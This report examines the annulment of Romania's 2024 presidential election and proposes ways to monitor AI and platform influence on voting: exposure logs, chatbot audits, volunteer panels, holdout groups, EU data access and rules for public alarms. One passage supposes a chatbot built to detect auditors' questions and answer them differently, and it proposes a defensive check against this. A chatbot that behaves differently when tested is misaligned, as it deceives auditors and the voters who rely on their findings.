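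The Venice Commission reviewed when courts may annul elections, at the request of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, but did not judge the Romanian ruling. JURIST's *Council of Europe determines legal standards for invalidating elections* (2025) quotes the Commission's view that voters must normally be able to trust that their vote is final. Lupășteanu's *Venice Commission* (2025) reports that the Commission also wanted courts to annul elections on their own initiative only in exceptional circumstances. The Commission added that such rulings should not rest on classified intelligence alone, because the public cannot verify it.

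The best argument for the annulment concerns campaign finance. Georgescu had declared zero campaign spending, which was hard to believe for a campaign that size, and much of the material promoting him lacked the labels that the law requires on political advertising. In Romania Insider's *Head of Romanian Constitutional Court explains decision to annul 2024 presidential elections* (2026), the court's president, Simina Tănăsescu, gives three grounds: violations of voters' rights, violations of candidates' rights and blatant disregard of the finance rules. None of these depends on counting changed votes. The judges also had only days before a run-off that could have made Georgescu president, and removing him afterwards would have been much harder.

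The judges who annulled the election had validated its first round four days earlier. They changed their minds because of a set of intelligence notes with little published evidence. Georgescu complained that he had no chance to answer the accusations. The ruling also discarded more than 9 million votes, most of them for other candidates. *Venice Commission*, by the Romanian human rights group APADOR-CH, argues that the annulment violated several standards in the Venice Commission's report.

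The European Court of Human Rights rejected Georgescu's application in February 2025, mainly because the right he relied on covers elections to a legislature, not to a presidency like Romania's. The decision therefore did not settle whether the annulment was justified, and politicians who cite it as approval are mistaken.

On the evidence available in December 2024, the judges had good grounds to believe that someone had broken the campaign rules on a large scale, but much weaker grounds for finding that this had distorted the vote. The annulment is hard to defend if it depends on that second finding.

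### The rerun, the prosecutions and the case against TikTok

The authorities barred Georgescu from the May 2025 rerun, and Simion took his place as the main nationalist candidate. Simion won about 41 per cent in the first round, slightly more than he and Georgescu had won together in November. He then lost the run-off on 18 May to Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, by about 46 per cent to 54.

Simion's first-round result fits the view that Georgescu's voters were mostly real nationalists or protesters who would have found another candidate. But the rerun doesn't show how people would have voted in 2024 without the manipulation. The annulment had angered many voters, the field of candidates was different, and the effects of earlier persuasion may have lasted. Manipulation also continued. Democracy Reporting International's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy* describes 323 suspicious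 TikTok accounts that impersonated candidates or parties in the five weeks before the vote.

In October 2026, prosecutors sent the businessman Bogdan Peșchir to trial on 874 alleged acts of corrupting voters, as Ilie (2026) reports in *Bogdan Peșchir, finanțatorul campaniei pe TikTok a lui Călin Georgescu*. Mediafax's *„Le-am dat șah-mat la TikTok. Punem președinte nou”* (2026) describes transcripts from the case file in which Peșchir offers Georgescu's campaign money and ways to push its livestreams up TikTok's rankings. Buciu (2026), in *Stenograme*, reports that Peșchir allegedly spent about €1 million or more on promoting Georgescu, and that a campaign for Ciucă, a rival candidate, was diverted to support Georgescu.

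A conviction would strengthen the court's finding on campaign finance, though only in hindsight. It would not supply the missing number of votes.

The charges against Georgescu himself concern other matters. In September 2025 prosecutors accused him of complicity in an attempt, after the annulment, to overthrow the constitutional order. Teraz.sk's *V Rumunsku obžalovali exkandidáta na prezidenta Georgescua z podvodu* (2026) reports a fraud charge from November 2026 over a group that operated until October 2023, a year before the election.

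The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in December 2024 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large platforms. SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024) explains that the proceedings concern TikTok's management of two risks: manipulation of its recommendation system and paid political content. Almost two years later, the Commission was still asking the company for evidence, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026).

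The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, from November 2026, concerns harm to users' mental health, not the Romanian election. In the election case, the Commission can fine TikTok up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover if the company failed to manage the risks properly. It does not have to show that any Romanian voted differently as a result.

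## What monitoring would be needed

Nobody could have told the Romanian judges how many votes the manipulation moved, because nobody had recorded which voters saw which content or kept a comparable group from seeing the manipulation. Recording exposure and setting up a comparison group both have to start before a campaign does.

### Six records

| Record | Who keeps it | When | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
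| Log of changes to models and rankings | AI companies and platforms | At every change | What the system produced or promoted |
| Chatbot audits | Independent auditors | Daily, from at least six months before the vote | What the system produced |
| Panel of volunteers who share what they see | Universities | Throughout the campaign | Exposure |
| Holdout group | Companies, with outside researchers doing the analysis | From before the campaign until after the vote | Effect on attitudes and vote choice |
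| Links to voter files | Researchers | After the election | Turnout |
| Precinct returns in a common format | Election authorities | Soon after the count | Votes, and where they moved |

Companies should log every change to a model, to the hidden instructions they give it and to the ranking of a feed. Each entry needs the exact time and the countries, languages and share of users affected. The software that releases updates should write the log automatically, because employees filling it in by hand could easily miss an unauthorised change like the one to Grok in 2025. Companies won't want to reveal commercial secrets in the middle of a campaign, but they can publish a hash of each day's log, which is a short code computed from the file. If anyone altered the log later, the code would no longer match. Companies should also keep a working copy of every model they release, so that auditors can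 ask it new questions after the election.

The audits would follow the method of Cen and colleagues, who asked chatbots the same questions almost every day in 2024. Auditors should keep some questions secret, so that no company can tune its model to them. Auditors should also test the ordinary app, since the version that companies sell to programmers may come with different instructions.

Auditors can't reproduce months of personal conversation, so a panel of volunteers has to supply it. They would install software, like the browser extension in the X experiment, that saves the feeds, search summaries and chatbot answers they see. Phones are harder to monitor because a browser extension can't record what appears in other apps. Europeans instead have a legal right to request a copy of their own data from a company, which they can then donate to researchers.

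A panel of 5,000 would measure widespread exposure well. If 8 per cent of its members saw the content, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 7.2 to 8.8 per cent. But only about five members would see content that reached one voter in 1,000.

Voter files add a reliable record of turnout in the United States, but researchers in many other countries can't get them. Precinct returns are public in more places but are awkward to use because authorities redraw and rename precincts between elections and sometimes report postal votes only for a whole county. A common format would give each precinct a permanent identifier, a map of its boundaries and separate totals for each way of voting. The US standards agency NIST has published such a format for election results, but states and counties don't have to use it.

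### Holdout groups as a standing tool

Researchers can use logs, audits and panels to establish what people saw, but not how they would have voted otherwise. To study that, a company would choose some users at random before the campaign and keep this holdout group on the version of the service they already had. Technology companies routinely use holdout groups to find out whether a new feature increases sales or time spent. With a standing holdout group for elections, researchers would survey its members and a sample of other users before and after the vote.

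The comparison works only if the holdout group is not exposed to the influence. If someone slants the model that serves every user, both groups are exposed to the slant and the comparison shows no difference. The holdout group should therefore use a frozen copy of the model that auditors examined before the campaign. A frozen model would lack later news, such as a candidate's withdrawal or a change of polling place, so both groups would need the same up-to-date search results. The comparison would not measure any slant in those results.

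For feeds, the company should draw the holdout group from new users or people who have not yet received a new ranking system, because switching an algorithm off may not undo its past influence. It could also withhold a feature from whole precincts, so that researchers could use official returns.

### How many people a study needs

Suppose researchers survey equal random samples of the holdout group and of other users in an evenly divided electorate. With *n* people in each sample, the standard error of the difference in A's vote share is √(0.5/*n*). For 80 per cent power, the effect has to be 2.8 times the standard error. To detect a difference of 1 point, the researchers therefore need

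*n* = 0.5 × (2.8 / 0.01)² = 39,200 people per group.

Researchers need far fewer people if they also ask everyone before the campaign how they intend to vote. Most people vote as they first intended, so researchers can subtract the variation that the earlier answers predict. If earlier and later answers have a correlation of *r*, the required sample size is multiplied by 1 − *r*². At a correlation of 0.9, this factor is 0.19, which leaves about 7,450 people per group.

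A correlation of 0.9 is plausible in a US presidential election, where few people change sides. It would have been much lower in Romania, where Georgescu rose from 5 to 23 per cent within months. With a correlation of 0.5, the study would need 29,400 people per group.

Refusals and dropouts increase the number of people needed. If a quarter of participants drop out before the final survey, getting 7,450 final responses requires about 9,900 participants at the start. If only 2 per cent of invited users agree to take part, the company has to put nearly 500,000 people in the holdout group. That is feasible for a large platform, since Facebook showed no message to about 613,000 users in its 2010 turnout experiment. Researchers can measure turnout from voter files without a survey. If 5 million voters used a chatbot and researchers could match all of them to voter files, a holdout group of 500,000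 would be large enough to detect a turnout effect of about 0.2 percentage points.

Researchers need a larger study to find out whether an effect changed the winner. In the earlier hypothetical contest, A won by 0.4 points. If half the voters used a chatbot that raised A's share among them by 1 point, it would add 1 point to A's overall margin. With 7,450 people per group, researchers would typically estimate that addition at between 0.3 and 1.7 points. They could show that the chatbot had influenced the vote, but could not rule out that A would have won anyway. To have an 80 per cent chance of ruling that out, they would need about 20,700 people per group.

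### Most alarms could be false

Suppose monitors screen 1,000 contests, and AI influence moved votes in 10 of them. Their test has 20 per cent power, about what a study of 5,000 precincts achieved in the earlier example, and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. It will flag about 2 of the 10 influenced contests and about 10 of the 990 clean ones. Only about one in six flagged contests will have been influenced, and the test will miss about eight that were.

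A second test on independent data would remove nearly all the false alarms, but if it had the same low power it would also remove most of the true ones. On average, 0.4 true alarms and 0.1 false ones would remain, compared with 6.4 and 0.1 if both tests had 80 per cent power. The second test must be independent. If a method misclassifies enthusiasm as fraud, as eforensics seems to have done in Pennsylvania, running it again on the same returns will repeat the error.

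Studying every contest with high statistical power would be too expensive. Even assuming a favourable correlation of 0.9, 1,000 contests with two groups of 7,450 each would require almost 15 million participants. Monitors would do better to choose a handful of contests in advance, mainly ones likely to be close, and study those with high power. They could still run cheap audits in the other contests, as long as nobody treats an odd result as a finding about votes.

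### What European law gives researchers

The European Union has gone furthest in requiring companies to keep and share this kind of evidence. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) puts special duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), these companies must assess risks to elections, undergo independent audits, publish a repository of advertisements, explain their algorithms to regulators and give researchers access to data. None of these duties requires a random holdout group.

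Under Article 40, researchers apply directly to the company for public data, but a national regulator has to vet them and their project before they can get internal data, such as records of who saw a post. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, lists seven conditions, including independence from commercial interests, adequate data security and a commitment to publish the results free of charge. The Irish regulator handles much of the vetting because many large platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland.

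Researchers have been able to apply for platforms' internal data under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) since October 2025, but the process has been slow. *The DSA two year on and what's next*, by the Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, describes a survey in which researchers expected to submit 602 applications in the first year, including 448 in the first six months. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports 49 applications by 19 May 2026. No researcher had obtained any data by then, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026).

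DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes how one team applied for TikTok data on the day the portal opened. About 80 working days later, the team learned that its application had failed on five of the seven conditions, although two members had taken part in a pilot for the scheme. Romania's official presidential campaign lasted 30 days, so vetted access can help researchers study an election afterward but is too slow to raise an alarm during one.

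Researchers also have to specify the data they want without knowing what a company holds, a situation Goanta and colleagues call a standoff. Even after a regulator approves a request, the company can ask for changes, and mediation may follow. The data catalogues that platforms have begun to prepare should make it easier to specify data.

The route to public data opened earlier, and the Commission has enforced it. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failures on researcher access. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has six months from July 2026 to speed up applications, provide data free and stop forbidding eligible researchers to collect public posts automatically. The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient. X is challenging the fine in court, and Law360's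 *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will join the case on X's side.

Access to public data is of limited use for monitoring if the platforms' research tools omit many of the posts that users see. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) describes an audit of Meta's and TikTok's official research tools. The auditors ran dummy accounts during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, saved everything the accounts saw, and then searched for the same posts with the research tools. Meta's tool leaves out accounts with too few followers, which excluded 49.35 per cent of the Instagram posts. On TikTok, between 17.7 and 23.3 per cent of posts became inaccessible within weeks, and the rate was about twice as high for political posts.

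The tools also supplied only 32 of the 186 technical data fields that TikTok sends to a user's browser. The missing fields included labels for AI-made content and signs that a platform had reduced a post's visibility. A researcher who relied on such data would underestimate exposure to the posts that a monitor most needs to see.

Chatbots are only now coming under these rules. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* gives the compliance deadline as January 2027, about three months before France elects a president. Bruns (2026) explains in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT was labelled a search engine because the law has no category for large AI services. The label could matter for elections because OpenAI might argue that its search duties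 don't cover conversations in which ChatGPT answers without searching the web.

Platforms must also publish yearly risk assessments and outside audits. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a searchable library of them. But according to Bekavac and Palmieri, auditors have mostly checked whether procedures exist, and X changed auditors after receiving a critical report. None of this helps much with American elections, because researchers can use Article 40 only to study risks in the EU.

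### National monitors in France, Canada and the United States

France has had a permanent agency for detecting foreign manipulation online, Viginum, since 2021. It belongs to the SGDSN, the defence and security secretariat under the prime minister. Paquette (2026), in *Ingérences étrangères*, reports that the government decided in June to give it more resources before the presidential election.

In October 2026 the interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, said there had been about a hundred foreign digital operations against the French presidential election since the summer (David, 2026, *La présidentielle déjà ciblée par « une centaine d’opérations » numériques d’ingérences étrangères*). The Senate was then debating a bill to strengthen the state's powers against interference. The count is evidence that manipulation occurred, but not that it reached many voters. Viginum's remit covers only foreign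 interference, so it excludes influence from a French party or from a chatbot with an unintended slant.

Canada has worked out more carefully who should warn the public. Under the 2019 Critical Election Incident Public Protocol, five senior civil servants decide during a campaign whether an incident threatens a free and fair election. They announced no such threat in 2019, 2021 or 2025. A panel will nearly always stay silent if its only alternative is to declare a threat to the whole election. In 2025 the government partly solved this problem with regular briefings, in which officials disclosed a Chinese-linked operation on WeChat about Mark Carney and explained that it had not met the panel's threshold.

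The Canadian Digital Media Research Network, a separate group of universities and civil society organisations, investigates online incidents, analyses social media and runs surveys. It is probably the closest existing model for an independent monitor, because it can compare what circulated with what people noticed and believed. But it has no holdout groups, so it can't separate the effect of a false story from the views people held before they saw it.

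The United States, by contrast, has cut back its monitoring. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and the cybersecurity agency CISA suspended staff who had worked on election disinformation and cut funding for a centre that shared threat information with election officials. The State Department closed its office on foreign information manipulation in April. In August the director of national intelligence announced deep cuts to the centre that coordinated intelligence on foreign influence. Supporters of the cuts argued that some of these bodies had pressed platforms to suppress lawful speech.

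The federal government therefore entered the midterm campaign much less able to watch for such operations. Local officials could not easily take over this work. Bode and Groome report that no federal law governs the use of AI in elections, and that the policy analyst Isabel Linzer found little communication between AI companies and election officials.

Universities have built some panels. Northeastern University's National Internet Observatory, for example, recruits Americans who agree to share data from their browsers and phones. Researchers can use such panels to measure exposure without a platform's consent. But the samples in published studies have been small for measuring votes: about 1,500 people in the study of Russian Twitter posts, and several hundred users of the extension in the X experiment.

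### The proposed AI Influence Observatory

Schroeder and colleagues propose joining these scattered efforts in an AI Influence Observatory, a network of universities, nongovernmental organisations and international institutions. Members would agree on standards of evidence, receive limited, privacy-protected data, and let approved researchers analyse it in secure systems. Journalists and whistleblowers would also contribute. For severe incidents that cross borders, an impartial international body would examine the claims and publish verified reports, which national regulators could use to justify enforcement or sanctions.

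The plan deals well with the problem that no single company or agency can see a whole operation. A network is also harder for one government to take control of or shut down, as the American cuts suggest.

Its weakness is that it would mostly collect evidence that manipulation occurred. It focuses on coordinated accounts, but a chatbot that slants millions of private answers doesn't use any. It also doesn't provide for holdout groups or repeated surveys of the same voters, so its verified reports might not have given the Romanian judges the number they were missing. It would be more useful if membership required large companies to keep a holdout group and let outsiders analyse it.

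Linking the reports to sanctions could also make the evidence worse. A company has less reason to volunteer data that may lead to its own punishment, and an accused government will attack the investigators. Air accident investigators in many countries face a similar problem and keep the search for causes separate from decisions about blame. The observatory could do the same by publishing findings and leaving penalties to regulators.

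### Privacy, refusal and misuse

Conversations with a chatbot can reveal someone's health, money troubles and politics, so a file linking them to a name and voting record would be dangerous if misused. Researchers can avoid creating such a file if the chatbot company holds the conversations, the election authority holds the turnout records, and a secure system reports only totals for large groups, similar to the matching method Facebook used in 2010. Panels raise another privacy problem because a volunteer's feed contains posts by friends who never agreed to take part. The software should remove private messages and names before any data leaves the volunteer's device.

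Many companies will refuse to cooperate unless a law compels them, and some will refuse even then. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X sold data for $5,000 a month while citing confidentiality to refuse researchers, which gives reason to doubt the privacy objection. Schroeder and colleagues suggest barring noncompliant companies from advertising markets or app stores, but warn that politicians could use such mandates selectively against platforms they dislike. If an operator runs a downloadable model privately, monitors would still have only the posts, the panels and the platforms' own records.

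Holdout groups raise ethical questions. In 2014 political scientists from Stanford and Dartmouth sent about 100,000 leaflets bearing Montana's state seal to voters before a judicial election in the state. The universities apologised after complaints, and a state official found that the experiment had broken campaign law. A holdout group is easier to defend because researchers add no political message and only delay a change whose effects nobody knows. But they must not withhold a plainly beneficial correction. If a company discovers that its chatbot gives the wrong election date, it should correct the answer for everybody immediately. For the same reason, a platform that finds a covert network should remove it, even though leaving it visible to some users would make a better experiment.

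A large holdout group can itself affect a close race. If a new feature would have moved 1 per cent of its users to A, withholding it from 500,000 of them lowers A's margin by 10,000 votes, a quarter of A's lead in the hypothetical contest. Releasing the feature to the other 4.5 million users has a much larger effect, and companies do that without asking anyone's permission. An ethics board should still approve the size of the group, and users should know that the company runs such comparisons and be able to opt out.

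A government that monitors political speech will be tempted to use the results against its opponents. Intelligence Online's *La création avortée d'un Viginum du ministère de l'intérieur sous Bruno Retailleau* (2026) describes an abandoned plan for a second Viginum inside the French interior ministry. Retailleau, whose staff worked on the plan in 2025 when he was minister, is now a candidate for president. The plan may not have been partisan, but a politician who may soon run for office shouldn't design the service that decides which campaign content looks suspicious. Election monitors need fixed budgets, leaders whom the government can't dismiss during a campaign, and a duty to publish their methods.

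A company could also fool monitors by programming its chatbot to recognise an auditor's questions and answer them differently, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run cleanly until it ended. The panel's donated conversations provide a check. If the chatbot favours a candidate noticeably more in those conversations than in its answers to similar audit questions, the auditors may be seeing a special version, although differences between users could also explain the gap.

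An operator might instead want to be caught. Schroeder and colleagues note that exposure can spread as much confusion as a successful deception. Someone could create clumsy fake accounts that praise a rival, let monitors find them, and leave the rival to explain them. The network TikTok linked to Georgescu had 78 accounts, and a prankster or an opponent could set up that many. Monitors should therefore report whom a network promoted separately from who ran it, and should not infer the second from the first.

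### Rules for public alarms

An alarm can itself change votes, as the Comey letter may have done. Monitors should therefore agree on the conditions for raising one before they know who it would help.

Monitors should register their main analysis in advance, including the data, the threshold and the contests it covers. Otherwise they can keep running tests until one gives a positive result. If a team runs 20 independent tests on a clean election, each with a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. Exploratory work is useful, but monitors should label it as such and test its findings on other data.

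Monitors should report each alarm with the error rates of the method that raised it and the number of contests they screened. They can estimate the error rates by running the method on past elections that nobody seriously disputes and on simulated returns with realistic mobilisation, as Alvarez, Grimmer and Meredith did with eforensics. "One of 12 alarms from 1,000 contests, of which we expect about 10 to be false" gives readers a much better idea of the evidence than "significant at the 1 per cent level".

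Before anyone announces that an AI-driven operation changed votes, a second team should repeat the analysis, with different data where possible. This will usually take until after the election. Monitors can disclose a fake network or a chatbot that gives the wrong polling date without waiting for this, because they can observe these directly and voters can act on the information.

Monitors should also fix their wording beforehand, so that an uncertain result doesn't turn into "rigged" or "no effect" in a press release.

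| What the evidence supports | Agreed wording |
|---|---|
| Manipulation confirmed, exposure unknown | "Manipulation occurred. We do not know how many voters it reached or whether it changed any votes." |
| Exposure measured, effect unknown | "About 8 per cent of voters saw the material. We do not know whether it changed any votes." |
| Effect estimated, interval includes zero | "We detected no change in votes, but a change in the margin of up to 1.4 points remains possible." |
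| Effect above zero, interval includes the winning margin | "The influence moved votes. It may or may not have changed the winner." |
| Whole interval above the winning margin | "The influence probably changed the winner." |

The third wording should always include a number, though the number would vary with the case. Two studies might both find nothing even if one could have missed a shift as large as 3 points and the other a shift of at most 0.2 points, and a court or a losing candidate needs to know how large a shift could have been missed. Monitors should publish these null results as promptly as their alarms, and correct a mistaken alarm in the same place and at the same length as the original.
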